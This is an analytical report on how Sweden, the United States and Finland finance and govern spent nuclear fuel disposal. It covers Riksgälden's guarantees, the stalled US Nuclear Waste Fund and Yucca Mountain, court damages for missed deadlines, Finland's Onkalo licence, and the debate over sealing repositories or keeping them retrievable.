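Fees protect taxpayers only if reactor owners keep paying, so each owner must also provide two guarantees, known as the financing amount and the supplementary amount.

The financing amount covers fees that the owner has not yet paid. To calculate it, Riksgälden assumes that the owner's reactors stop at once, then subtracts the owner's share of the fund from the expected cost of dealing with the waste that already exists. For Forsmark, the proposed amount for 2027–2029 is SEK 6.5 billion. If Forsmark's owner stopped paying, this sum and the owner's share of the fund should together be enough to finish the work, provided that costs and investment returns are as expected.

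The supplementary amount covers a possible shortfall in the reactor owner's share of the fund. To calculate it, Riksgälden runs many simulations with varying costs, inflation and returns, assuming no further fees or guarantees. It then finds the sum needed for the owner's share to be above zero at the end of the programme in 90 per cent of the simulations. For Forsmark, this is SEK 25.3 billion, almost four times the financing amount.

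The proposed guarantees total about SEK 88 billion, more than the fund holds. But they are much less secure than the fund because they are promises from the reactor companies' parent companies. A serious accident or a collapse in electricity prices could bankrupt a reactor company and weaken its parent at the same time. The Swedish state owns Vattenfall, the main owner of Forsmark and Ringhals. If Vattenfall could not honour its guarantee, taxpayers would lose money as its owners and also have to pay for the waste.

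The 90 per cent figure rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that Riksgälden can never correct the fee again, so it isn't a forecast that the system will fail one time in ten. But the simulations depend on estimates of how far costs might differ from what is expected, and those estimates have been too low in the past. Riksgälden assumes a spread of 25 per cent around the expected cost, slightly wider than the 22 per cent in SKB's analysis. The guarantees make it much less likely that the state will have to pay while the owners or their parent companies still exist.

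### What the state is left with

Residual responsibility is the duty that falls on the state once operators have paid, failed or closed the repository. In Sweden, if an owner cannot pay and its fund share and guarantees run out, only the state is left to continue the work. The state also takes over the repository after SKB has sealed it, even if no owner has failed. A 2020 amendment to the Nuclear Activities Act made the state's ultimate responsibility explicit.

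The Swedish National Debt Office says on its website that the polluter pays, "not future taxpayers". That is a fair description of the period the fee calculation covers, which ends in the 2090s, but no one has calculated a fee for repairing a leak in 2500. A government that decided then to drill new wells for a village or dig up a damaged canister would have to use its own taxpayers' money.

The best argument for this arrangement is that the expected cost after sealing is close to zero. The repository should need no maintenance, and Sweden's safety rules limit the risk it may pose to future generations. It would also be hard to keep a company liable for thousands of years.

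The expected cost is low, but an expensive outcome is still possible, and Sweden has given future governments the duty to deal with it without the money to do so. If it happened, the government of the time would be responsible for a dangerous site and would have to decide for itself how to help the people living above it.

### Waste from new reactors

The fund and the Forsmark repository were designed for Sweden's existing 12 reactors. The government that took office in 2022 wanted to build the equivalent of ten large new ones by 2045, which would need their own waste programme. In April 2026 it estimated the programme's fixed costs at SEK 122 billion (very roughly €11 billion), but they could rise to SEK 183 billion. The costs would run from 2035 to 2159.

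Tracey (2026) reports in *Sweden backs nuclear expansion plan* that the state would negotiate to take on "a share of fixed costs with the first actor" while waiting for other companies to build reactors and join the programme. The first actor is Videberg Kraft, a company set up by Vattenfall to build about 1,500 megawatts of small reactors beside the Ringhals plant. Some press accounts described the proposal more broadly, as money the state would spend.

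The government's reason is that a repository programme has high fixed costs, however little waste it handles. If Videberg Kraft's reactors ran for 60 years at 90 per cent of full output, they would deliver about 710 billion kWh. Fixed costs of SEK 122 billion would then come to 17 öre per kWh before discounting, and costs of SEK 183 billion would come to 26 öre. If Sweden instead built 5,000 megawatts, the limit of its current aid scheme, the same costs would come to between 5 and 8 öre per kWh. Discounting would lower all these figures, since much of the spending comes after the electricity is produced, but the first builder would still pay over three times as much per kWh if nobody else built as it would if the full 5,000 megawatts were built.

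Vattenfall has said that waste costs could make new reactors unprofitable, especially if companies build only a few, according to Європейська правда's *Швеція планує витратити майже $20 млрд на сховище ядерних відходів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report by the Swedish broadcaster SVT. Riksgälden had been working on the same problem, which it calls programme risk. Its task included proposing how the state could reduce that risk by taking on some of it, according to *Delredovisning av uppdrag att utreda finansiering av kärnavfall från nya reaktorer*, its first report to the government on new reactors. The follow-up, *Delredovisning 2 av uppdrag att utreda finansiering av kärnavfall från nya reaktorer*, contained a draft law that kept the existing system of fees and guarantees.

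Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, leader of the Centre Party, which was then in opposition, called the spending completely unreasonable and said that energy companies should pay for their own waste. Rickard Nordin, the party's energy spokesman, complained that the government was committing Swedes to a 120-year plan shortly before an election, according to taz's *Schweden investiert in AKW*.

Whether the plan departs from the rule that beneficiaries pay depends largely on whether other companies build more reactors after the first ones and pay their full share of the fixed costs, including the part the state has carried. If they do, the state will have made something like a loan, and the users of nuclear electricity will have paid in the end. If nobody else builds, taxpayers will bear the state's share of the costs, and some of them will be paying in the 2150s for electricity used long before they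 were born. The Financing Act is meant to prevent this for the existing reactors.

The state's ownership of Videberg Kraft weakens the objection somewhat. According to Regeringskansliet's *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026), the government decided on 25 June 2026 to become a part-owner. The state is due to hold 60 per cent, Vattenfall 20 per cent, and a group of industrial companies that includes Volvo and Saab the remaining 20 per cent. Taxpayers would receive most of any profit. But the profits would arrive while the reactors ran and could easily go on ordinary public spending, whereas the waste costs would continue for decades afterwards. The taxpayers of 2159 would benefit from the state's share of the profits only if the state put some of the money aside.

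A stronger defence is that the state has more influence than Videberg Kraft over how many reactors Sweden builds. Anna Borg, Vattenfall's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International that the whole agreement is based on giving each risk to the party best able to control it. On that principle, the state should carry the risk that national policy changes and leaves the first builder solely responsible for a repository.

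The same principle counts against the state paying for cost overruns that the companies could have prevented. The government asked parliament for permission to negotiate over both the fixed costs and increases in them, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state to take stake in nuclear development firm*. If the state covers a large part of the increases, the companies will have less reason to keep costs down or to produce the frank estimates that Riksgälden spent years demanding from SKB.

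The plan may still change. The government lost its majority in the September 2026 election, by 173 seats to 176, according to Realtid's *Regeringen föll*. A new government will probably have to decide whether to go ahead, because the transfer of shares to the state and the European Commission's ruling on state aid are both expected in the second half of 2027. The waste agreement also depends on that ruling. The Social Democrats, the largest opposition party, don't want to stop the project, but they want a broad agreement on energy policy before the investment decision.

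## The United States fund: money collected and waste not removed

Swedish reactor owners remain responsible for their spent fuel until they have disposed of it. Under the US Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, reactor owners would instead pay a waste fee, and the federal government would take their spent fuel and bury it. The owners paid the fee for 31 years. The Department of Energy had to start taking the fuel by 1998 but has never done so.

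### What each side promised

The act set the fee at a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour from April 1983, so a household that used 10,000 kWh of nuclear electricity a year would have paid $10 through its bills. The fee is roughly 1 öre per kWh, about a third of Sweden's lowest current fee, although the Swedish fee also covers dismantling reactors. For fuel used before April 1983, owners owed a one-off charge at an equivalent rate.

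In return, the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* required the Secretary of Energy to begin disposing of the fuel "not later than January 31, 1998". The Department of Energy put the terms into a standard contract in 1983. Owners had little choice about signing, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not issue or renew a reactor licence unless the owner had a contract or was negotiating one in good faith.

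The act requires the Secretary to check every year whether the fee will cover the cost of disposal, and to propose a change if it won't. But the fee stayed at a tenth of a cent until 2014, by which time consumer prices had more than doubled. The act also has no equivalent of Sweden's guarantees. If the fund ran short, the department could borrow from the Treasury, within limits that Congress sets, but it would have to repay the loan from the fund, which it could do only if enough money were still coming in.

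### The choice and abandonment of Yucca Mountain

Under the original act, the department would compare candidate sites and choose two. It examined nine places and narrowed them to three, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state. In 1987 Congress, citing the cost of studying all three, told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Speaker of the House was then from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, and many Nevadans concluded that Congress had picked their state because its delegation was the weakest.

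The department was due to begin taking fuel in January 1998, but by then it had not applied for a licence. The Secretary of Energy declared the site suitable in 2002, and Congress overrode Nevada's formal objection. The department applied to the NRC in 2008.

Two years later the Obama administration gave up on the site. It asked the NRC for permission to withdraw the application permanently, closed the office that ran the programme and appointed a commission to look for alternatives. According to the congressional memo on Hill Heat, it did so for policy reasons, not because of technical problems with the site. Harry Reid of Nevada, then the Senate majority leader, was a determined opponent of the project. Congress has provided no money for Yucca Mountain since 2010.

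The federal appeals court in Washington then ruled against the government twice in 2013. In August it ordered the NRC to resume its review of the application. The NRC concluded in 2015 that the application met the technical requirements, including one for safety over a million years. But it still had to hear about 300 objections from affected parties before it could decide on a licence. Neither the department nor Congress has acted to restart that process.

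In the November ruling, the court agreed with state utility regulators that customers should not have to pay the fee for a disposal programme the government had abandoned. Without a site or a plan, the Secretary had no credible estimate of costs to compare with the fee. The department stopped charging it in May 2014.

The fee had been bringing in about $750 million a year, so by the end of 2026 the fund will have missed out on more than $9 billion in fees. The ruling was fair to customers who were paying for a service they weren't getting. But the reactors still produce about 2,000 tons of spent fuel a year, and today's customers contribute nothing towards disposing of it. If the fund proves too small, later customers or taxpayers will have to make up the difference.

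### The fund's accounts

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the following figures, in millions of dollars. The table leaves out a few very small items.

| | 1983 to September 2025 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from commercial reactor owners | 21,790 | 8 |
| Interest and other revenue | 37,349 | 1,947 |
| Received for defence waste | 3,768 | 0 |
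| Spent on the first repository, including Yucca Mountain | 7,530 | 2 |
| Other spending | 3,983 | 20 |
| Balance at the end of September 2025 | 51,435 | up 1,932 |

The fund has earned far more in interest than reactor owners have paid into it. Spending since 1983 totals $11.5 billion, about half of what the owners paid. In the latest year the fund earned more than $5 million a day, while the department spent $22 million on the waste programme all year. About $8 million of that came from general government money rather than the fund, and $4.1 million went to a board that reviews the department's technical work.

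The fund's money is accounted for. The accounting firm KPMG concluded that the accounts were fairly presented, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund’s Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025). KPMG reported one significant weakness, in the controls over who could use the fund's computer systems. This appears to be the latest published audit, although the 2026 financial year ended in September.

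The fund grew between September 2024 and September 2025, although two published balances can make it seem to have shrunk. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) gives $52.2 billion for September 2024, while the department gives $51.4 billion for a year later. The first figure almost certainly includes money that reactor owners still owed, because the fund then had about $49.5 billion in cash and investments, and owners owed it another $2.7 billion. Including money owed, the balance in September 2025 was $54.2 billion.

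Most of the debt is presumably one-time charges for fuel used before 1983. Some owners have put off paying these charges until the government collects the fuel. That would explain why the department billed owners $121 million in the latest year, long after the ordinary fee had stopped, but received only $8 million.

### Why the department cannot simply spend the balance

The act lets the Secretary spend the fund only "subject to appropriations", so Congress must first vote to release the money. The Secretary also cannot use it to build any facility that Congress has not expressly authorised.

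Budget rules made those votes harder to win. *The Path Forward for Nuclear Waste in the U.S.* (Barrett, Macfarlane and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to White House budget policy and later laws, especially the deficit-control act of 1985. Lake Barrett once ran the department's waste office, and Allison Macfarlane chaired the NRC. They explain that the government counted fee income as reducing the deficit, as it did tax revenue, while spending on the repository had to compete with everything else in the annual budget.

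Suppose reactor owners paid $750 million in a year and the Department of Energy asked for $500 million to work on Yucca Mountain. The $750 million reduced the deficit whether or not anyone worked on the repository. To approve the $500 million, Congress had to cut something else or accept a larger deficit. A member of Congress with no reactor in the district had little reason to vote for the spending.

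Barrett and colleagues argue that these rules defeated the funding arrangement Congress had hoped to create. That is largely right, but the 1982 act required a vote to spend the money from the start, so Congress always had the power to collect it and not spend it.

The act also allows the Treasury to invest unspent money only in the federal government's own debt. When an owner paid $100 into the fund, the Treasury took the cash and gave the fund a $100 bond. The government could then spend the cash on anything. When the department needs the $100, the Treasury will have to raise it through taxes, new borrowing or cuts elsewhere, just as it would if the fund had never existed. It will have to raise the interest it owes in the same way.

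The bonds have value because they show how much the government owes to the disposal programme, and the United States has a strong record of paying its debts. The fees may also have helped later taxpayers if they led the government to borrow less from the public. But if Congress responded to the smaller deficit by spending more or taxing less, the country saved nothing. It is hard to know how much of each happened.

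Sweden's fund, by contrast, owns shares in Swedish and foreign companies, which it can sell to pay for canisters without the Swedish government having to raise the money. American taxpayers in 2060 may well have to pay for a repository that electricity customers thought they had paid for by 2014.

### Damages for the missed deadline

The department broke its contracts with all the owners when it failed to take any fuel in January 1998. An appeals court had already established this in an earlier case, and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the federal government, followed that precedent in 2006 when it found the government liable to the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant. Most disputes since then have been about how much the government owes.

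Owners can recover the extra cost of storing fuel that the government should have taken, such as casks and guards. They can't claim for costs they haven't yet incurred, as the Court of Federal Claims noted in another case, so they file repeated claims. Connecticut Yankee, whose plant closed in 1996, asked for a sixth round of damages in the spring, according to *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* (Lotshaw, 2026).

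In September 2026 an appeals court upheld awards of $145 million to Connecticut Yankee and the owners of two other closed plants (Goldberg, 2026, *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case*). The government had argued for a deduction because a trust fund the companies were legally required to maintain had earned money on its investments. The court rejected that argument and described the government's breach as continuing (introduction to the opinion, reproduced on Fed Circuit Blog).

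The courts decided that the government must pay this money from the Judgment Fund, a permanent, taxpayer-funded account for settling claims against the United States, rather than from the waste fund. If it came from the waste fund, owners would get their own fees back as compensation, and less would remain for disposal.

Congress has to vote to spend money on a repository, but the Judgment Fund needs no vote to pay damages for the failure to build one. It paid $500 million over spent fuel in the 2024 financial year and $1.1 billion in 2025, or about $3 million a day. A politician who wants to avoid a fight with Nevada can let the damages accumulate, and no department has to give up part of its budget to cover them.

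The department estimates that the government could owe up to about $44 billion on top of the $12.2 billion already paid. That would bring the total to about $56 billion, more than the waste fund holds. Barrett and colleagues think the final bill will probably be higher, because the estimates assume that the department will start taking fuel fairly soon. Newswise's *DOE To Breach 16-Year Legal Obligation To Manage Used Nuclear Fuel* (1998), an industry press release from the day before the deadline, had already put the liabilities at up to $56 billion, though a dollar was worth about twice as much then.

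Only companies with a contract can claim these damages. The San Onofre plant in California closed in 2013, and about 1,600 tonnes of its spent fuel is still on the site. The plant's neighbours can't claim anything for living beside the fuel because they have no contract with the department, and the same is true of someone born in 2300. Others have won cases about spent fuel, but the courts gave them orders about what the government had to do rather than money. The states of Washington and South Carolina, for example, helped to force the NRC to resume its review.

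The damages compensate the fuel's owner for a financial harm. They also help the neighbours indirectly, because much of the money pays for storage that keeps the fuel safe. But the amount depends on the owner's storage costs, not on how many people live nearby or how long they remain exposed.

### Contracts for new reactors

The department has since rewritten the standard contract for new reactors so that it is much less likely to owe damages. It negotiated such a contract in 2008 with Southern Company, which was planning two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023).

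Under the amended contract, the department has until ten years after a reactor's licence expires, including any extension, to finish taking its fuel. American reactors usually get a 40-year licence and a 20-year extension, so the deadline falls about 70 years after the reactor starts. Vogtle's new reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, which puts their deadline in the 2090s.

Even then the department may owe very little. The contract excuses a delay that was caused by Congress's failure to act and that the department could not have prevented. Congress's refusal to fund a repository might well qualify. The contract also caps damages for missing the deadline at $5 million a year, in 2008 dollars. Bowen and Ponangi point out that the department did not publish the new text in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and seems never to have explained the changes.

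The new terms have some merit. They keep the government from making a near-term promise it probably can't keep, and they make the plant's owner and customers pay for storage in the meantime. That is closer to the principle that beneficiaries should pay than charging taxpayers would be.

When the reactor closes, its customers will stop buying its electricity, and its owner may have no other business. Neither will have paid a waste fee unless the government has reinstated it. The people living near the plant in 2095 could inherit the fuel without a disposal site or a well-funded owner. The government might owe at most a few million dollars a year for leaving it there.

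Bowen and Ponangi want the department to take fuel from new reactors sooner and to remain liable if Congress does nothing. Keeping the department liable would restore a penalty for delay, but the government has been paying such a penalty under the old contracts for years and still has no place to put the fuel.

### Looking for a state that will say yes

In January 2026 the department tried a new approach and invited states to volunteer to host the innovation campuses. On 1 December it announced that it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma, three of the six states that had signed memoranda. None of the agreements is final. Idaho is still negotiating, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026), but its governor has promised to protect the aquifer beneath eastern Idaho.

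Utah's application for a nuclear campus proposes a permanent repository as well as temporary storage at a remote site in Tooele County. State legislators are drafting bills to exempt the campus from Utah's restrictions on high-level waste, according to KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026). HEAL Utah, an environmental group, fears that the campus will become a dump for the whole country.

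Oklahoma wants private companies to pay for its nuclear lifecycle campus. One of them, Deep Isolation, would drill boreholes as oil companies do and place canisters horizontally deep underground, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026). The state has never generated nuclear electricity, so its residents would take on waste from power used elsewhere. At a meeting in November, a representative of Honor the Earth, an environmental group, warned that the federal push could threaten tribal sovereignty.

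States are volunteering, which matters because Nevada never did. But a governor who wants jobs from fuel factories and data centres may be less interested once the talks turn to permanent disposal, and the next governor may have no interest. Residents near the sites may also object.

Congress would also have to approve a new disposal site. Jeff Starling, a former Oklahoma energy secretary who works on the state's bid, said that nuclear power has support from both parties but that he didn't know whether the incoming Congress would pass the necessary law (KGOU, *Hurdles remain in Oklahoma’s path to nuclear lifecycle campus*, 2026).

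The department originally expected the first facilities to open around 2027. Its December announcement gave no date for the next steps, according to KSL's *Utah moves 1 step closer to hosting nuclear energy campus*. Mike Levin, the congressman for the San Onofre area, hopes a train could carry fuel away from the plant by the end of the 2030s, 10News reported in *San Onofre nuclear waste removal gains momentum as states explore storage options*.

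### Who held the money, and who chose the site

Barrett and colleagues blame both the way the government held the money and the department's control of the programme. They propose a corporation led by reactor owners, similar to SKB. The corporation would receive the fund's interest each year without a further vote by Congress, and would get access to the rest later. The Great American Outdoors Act of 2020 is a precedent, since it lets the government spend certain revenue on parks and public land without asking Congress again.

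Others put more weight on how the government chose the site. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure* criticises a system that used politics to pick the host state and welcomes the invitation to volunteers. Its author also contributed to the report by Barrett and colleagues, who want any new repository to have its hosts' voluntary agreement before it is licensed. The two explanations are compatible, but they differ on how much could have been achieved through better custody of the money alone.

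The history before 2010 suggests that more money would not have been enough. Congress released money in those years, and the department used it to study Yucca Mountain and prepare a full licence application. More money might have sped up this work, but it would not have made Nevada willing to accept the waste. Private projects have met the same resistance. Holtec, a nuclear company, had a licence for a storage site in New Mexico but cancelled the project in October 2025 because of the state's opposition, according to an article in C3 News Mag that argues for new legislation.

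Suppose that from 1983 an independent company had held the fees in shares and bonds, and could spend them without asking Congress. Congress could still have chosen Nevada in 1987, and Nevada would still have fought the decision. But in 2010 the administration could not have ended the project just by telling its own department to withdraw the licence application. The company could have continued and might have won the licence. Holding the money this way could therefore have produced a repository, but Nevada would have been forced to accept it after opposing it for decades. Whether that counts as success depends on how much one thinks a state's refusal should matter.

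The choice of site explains more of the failure, but the rules for spending the fund made the project much easier for opponents to stop. They only needed Congress not to vote for the money, and didn't have to prove that Yucca Mountain was unsafe or persuade Congress to repeal the law that designated it.

Those rules could also put a willing host state at risk. If Utah agreed to a repository, it would depend on Congress to keep funding the work for decades, and a change of majority could leave it with a half-finished repository or temporary storage that never ended. Given what happened to the existing fund, a state has good reason to ask who will control the money before it signs.

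Getting both things right would still take a long time. Canada set up an independent waste organisation after passing a law in 2002 and chose a site in 2024. If Congress created a similar body in 2027 and it worked at the same pace, it would choose a site in about 2049, about 50 years after the department should have collected the first fuel.

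## Finland's Onkalo licence and the transfer of responsibility to the state

Finland asked the west-coast municipality of Eurajoki for its consent before approving a repository there, which the United States has only recently begun to do. The power company TVO already ran two reactors in Eurajoki, on the island of Olkiluoto, and the repository, called Onkalo, is under the same island. Posiva, which TVO owns jointly with the energy company Fortum, applied for the first approval in 1999 and received the last licence in 2026.

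### Who could have stopped the project

The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987) requires a project of this size to obtain a decision in principle first. The government must judge whether the project meets the Act's general test of being in line with "the overall good of society".

Four bodies could have ended the project at this stage. The government could not go ahead if a preliminary assessment by the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK) gave it reason to doubt that the repository could be safe. Eurajoki's council also had to agree, and voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. The government approved the project that December. Parliament could accept or overturn the government's decision but not amend it, and accepted it by 159 votes to 3 in May 2001.

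Eurajoki's veto was far stronger than Nevada's, which Congress overrode in 2002, but the council's choice wasn't entirely free. Since 1994 the act has required waste from Finnish power reactors to stay in Finland, with minor exceptions, and TVO was already storing spent fuel at Olkiluoto. A refusal would have left that fuel there until another municipality agreed to take it. Eurajoki would also have lost the property tax it expected from the repository, though it would have kept out the fuel from Fortum's reactors at Loviisa, on the south coast.

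The later licences did not require Eurajoki's consent or a vote in parliament. The government granted the construction licence in November 2015, after a favourable opinion from STUK. Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021 and asked for it to start in March 2024. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to the end of June 2026, which STUK also missed. On 4 August 2026 STUK concluded that the repository met the safety requirements, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026). The government, which could not issue the licence without a positive opinion, issued it on 22 October, as Posiva announced in *Historiallinen päätös* (2026).

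STUK was evidently willing to keep Posiva waiting. It is less clear whether it would ever have refused outright, because by 2026 Posiva had already built the tunnels and the plant that seals fuel into canisters. Posiva began drilling the first hole for a canister on 26 August, eight weeks before it had the licence, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026). The municipality and parliament voted when stopping the project would have cost little, but they knew much less about it. Eurajoki's council gave its consent 26 years before STUK finished checking whether the repository would be safe.

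Future projects, including any second Finnish repository, will not need the parliamentary vote that gave Onkalo broad political backing. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in June 2026, and under the approved text the government makes the decision in principle (Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026)). Heikki Vestman, a member of parliament who backed the change, said that it would speed up licensing and that parliament would receive a report on the decisions instead (Verkkouutiset's *Heikki Vestman*). Another member, Minja Koskela, proposed rejecting the whole bill at its second reading (Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp* (2026)). Supporters said that the drafters had strengthened the role of municipalities after consulting on the bill (Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 26/2026 rd* (2026)).

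### What the licence allows

Posiva may dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, enough to fill about 3,300 canisters. It may also bury up to 1,500 cubic metres of less radioactive waste from its own plant and its owners' reactors, and small amounts from hospitals and research institutes.

Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year. At that rate the work would take only 55 years, but Posiva expects to continue into the 2120s. This is probably because Olkiluoto's third reactor, which began regular operation in 2023, should run for about 60 years, and its last fuel must then cool for decades.

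The licence expires at the end of 2070, and the decision on whether to renew it will fall to a government made up mostly of people who are children today. Until then, TVO and Fortum are responsible for ensuring that Posiva has enough money, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026).

Within ten years of receiving the licence, Posiva must give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated justification of the repository's long-term safety. The 1987 act allows up to 15 years between safety assessments of a repository, but STUK wanted an earlier one. Posiva has so far tested its methods without burying any spent fuel, and STUK expects the first years of operation to show how they can be improved.

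According to World Nuclear News, Posiva still has tests to finish and cannot start operating until a STUK inspection confirms that it has met all the conditions for safe operation. In August Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, but it declined to give a schedule when it received the licence. By early December there was no sign that STUK had completed the inspection. In its press release of 2 December, *IAEA:n arvio* (2026), STUK welcomed an international review's praise for Finland's progress on disposal but didn't mention a start.

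### A fund that lends money back

Finland's State Nuclear Waste Management Fund is meant to ensure that society has the money and expertise to manage the waste whatever happens to the operators. It is outside the state budget and includes a separate fund for research, according to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment (2024).

The ministry estimates the cost of dealing with all the waste an operator has produced so far, including the dismantling of its reactors. The estimate uses today's prices and no discounting. The operator's share of the fund is supposed to match it. If L is the estimated cost, S the operator's share at the start of the year and i the return on that share, the operator pays L − (S + i).

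Suppose an operator's share of the fund is €1,000 million and earns €20 million over the year. If new fuel raises the estimated cost to €1,050 million, the operator pays in the missing €30 million. If it instead spends the year burying old fuel and the estimate falls to €980 million, the fund pays it €40 million. The fund works like a deposit, because operators pay for the work themselves and get their money back as the remaining cost falls.

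In one respect, the Finnish system protects later taxpayers better than the Swedish one, which relies on guarantees to cover the shortfall if a reactor closes early. If a Finnish reactor closed tomorrow, its operator should already have paid for the waste, although the operator of a new reactor may build up its share gradually and pledge security for the rest.

The Finnish rule is stricter still because it does not discount future costs. An operator deposits the full €1 million for a job that will cost that much in a century, rather than its much smaller present value, although investment returns then reduce the operator's later payments.

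The use of the money is more questionable. For most of the fund's history, an operator could borrow back up to 75 per cent of its share, at interest and against security, and the state could borrow the rest. An operator with a share of €1,000 million could have borrowed back €750 million.

The arrangement gave power companies affordable capital, and the security made the loans safer. But society needs the fund most if an operator fails, and a failed operator can't repay its loan. If the security then sold for only 80 per cent of the loan, the fund would be €150 million short just as the state took over the work. The American fund, by contrast, lent its money to the federal government, which can raise taxes to repay it.

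A working group the ministry appointed in 2018 proposed changes to how the fund invests. The fund then held about €2.6 billion and was expected to operate well into the 2100s, according to World Nuclear News' *Recommendations made for Finnish waste management*. The ministry has since brought Posiva into the same system for covering waste costs.

### The payment at the handover

When STUK accepts that the closed repository is permanent, the 1987 act requires the operators to pay the state a lump sum for monitoring the waste. Their duty to manage it then ends, and the state becomes its owner.

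The companies that produced Finland's nuclear waste must pay for the period after the repository closes when the state takes over responsibility for the waste. This payment is the closest the Finnish system comes to a transfer to later generations. Sweden's fee also covers some monitoring, but the Finnish act makes payment a condition of releasing the companies from responsibility.

The payment to the state still funds protection. It covers monitoring, but not repairs or treatment for anyone who falls ill. It may add little protection, because the act requires a repository to be safe without surveillance. A resident of Eurajoki in 2300 might benefit from a test of the well water but would have no claim to a share of the money.

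The sum needn't be large. If monitoring cost €1 million a year and the state earned 2 per cent a year above inflation, €50 million would pay for it indefinitely. But that works only if every government keeps the money for that purpose. If parliament spends it on schools in the 2120s, taxpayers in 2300 will have to pay for the monitoring themselves.

The payment also depends on the law in force when Onkalo closes. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, has amended the 1987 act about 30 times since it took effect in 1988, and a replacement act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a parliamentary committee report. The new act still makes licence holders responsible for their waste and its cost. Later parliaments will have about a century to change the terms, and the companies that would have to pay could lobby them during that time.

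Independent scrutiny may decrease after the handover. Under the 1987 act, a permanently closed repository no longer counts as a nuclear facility, so the regular safety assessments will presumably end. The state will own the waste, and a state agency will monitor it. The international reviewers who praised Finland in November had already found a smaller case of this problem. STUK regulates radioactive waste but is also involved in running the state's store for it, and the reviewers wanted a clearer separation between the two roles.

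### Should later generations be able to reopen it?

People disagree about how much choice to leave to those who inherit the waste. Supporters of final closure want to seal it so that nobody has to look after it, while those who favour retrievability want it to stay reasonably easy to remove, in case later generations find a fault in the repository or a use for the fuel.

The argument for closure is that people who got no electricity from the reactors shouldn't have to guard the waste. A sealed repository is designed to stay safe without maintenance, while an open one needs pumps, ventilation, guards and trained staff. If a war or an economic collapse ended that maintenance, water would flood the tunnels while some canisters lacked their full protection of clay and rock.

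One reply is that a burden can be worth having if it comes with control. The people of 2200 may know far more about copper corrosion than anyone does now, and they may consider today's safety standards too lax. Finnish law judges the exposure from buried waste by what is acceptable at the time of disposal. Sealing the repository therefore commits later people to a standard they did not choose, when they might prefer to keep the repository open and pay a few guards.

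That argument is reasonable for people who have a working state and money to spend, but it fails for people who have neither, whom an open repository would endanger most. Nobody can know which group will be living at Olkiluoto in 2400.

Germany's Asse mine supports the case for being able to correct mistakes. Between 1967 and 1978, Germany put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into this disused salt mine. Salt water has been seeping in since 1988, and in 2010 the authorities concluded that it was best to retrieve the drums. They had not been stored for retrieval, so the work is slow and very expensive, and taxpayers are paying for it. Supporters of closure reply that Asse was an old mine with known water problems and is poor evidence about a purpose-built repository in hard rock. They are right about the geology, but the people who chose Asse were also confident that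 it would stay dry.

Reuse is a weaker argument for keeping the fuel easy to reach. Spent fuel is still mostly uranium, and Onkalo's 6,500 tonnes should contain roughly 60 tonnes of plutonium, which future reactors might burn. But plutonium can also be used in weapons, so easy access would also make it easier to build bombs. And if the fuel ever became valuable enough, the people who wanted it could pay to dig it out.

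Sealing a repository makes retrieving the waste expensive but not impossible. At its underground laboratory at Äspö, SKB surrounded a full-size canister with clay and heated it for about five years. In 2006 its engineers dug out part of the swollen clay, loosened the rest with salt water and lifted the canister out. Doing this for 3,300 canisters in tunnels full of clay would be a huge project, but a rich country could manage it.

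In 1999 the Finnish government required that the canisters remain retrievable in case new technology made retrieval the better option, but a 2008 decree dropped the requirement. The act now requires only that long-term safety "does not require the surveillance of the disposal site", and it doesn't forbid reopening the repository. France, by contrast, has required since 2006 that a deep repository stay reversible for at least 100 years.

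In practice, the two countries differ less than they appear to. Posiva will bury canisters for about a century, and during that time Finns can stop, change the design or remove canisters, though each filled tunnel makes this more expensive. People in the 2120s will make the final decision on whether to close Onkalo, and would have to pay to keep it open if they refused.

Final closure is the better default because its worst outcome depends less on whether later people can look after the repository. Opening a sealed repository would leave them with a large bill, but an open one they couldn't look after could expose them to the waste. People who retrieve fuel to use it can set the cost against the fuel's value, while those who retrieve it because a canister has failed would be paying for someone else's mistake. The Finnish lump sum is for monitoring, so it would help them find the fault but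 would not pay for the repair.

### Keeping the knowledge alive

Later generations can make these choices only if they know the repository exists. The licence requires Posiva to identify the most important data and store them so that the state can use them after closure. Finnish law also lets STUK prohibit drilling and other work at the site, with the restriction recorded in the land register.

These measures should work for as long as Finland has a functioning government and people consult the land register, which could easily be a few centuries. Beyond that, language becomes a problem, since the first printed book in Finnish dates from 1543 and modern Finns find it hard to read. American rules for WIPP, a repository for military waste in New Mexico, are more pessimistic and don't allow planners to count on guards and fences for more than 100 years after closure.

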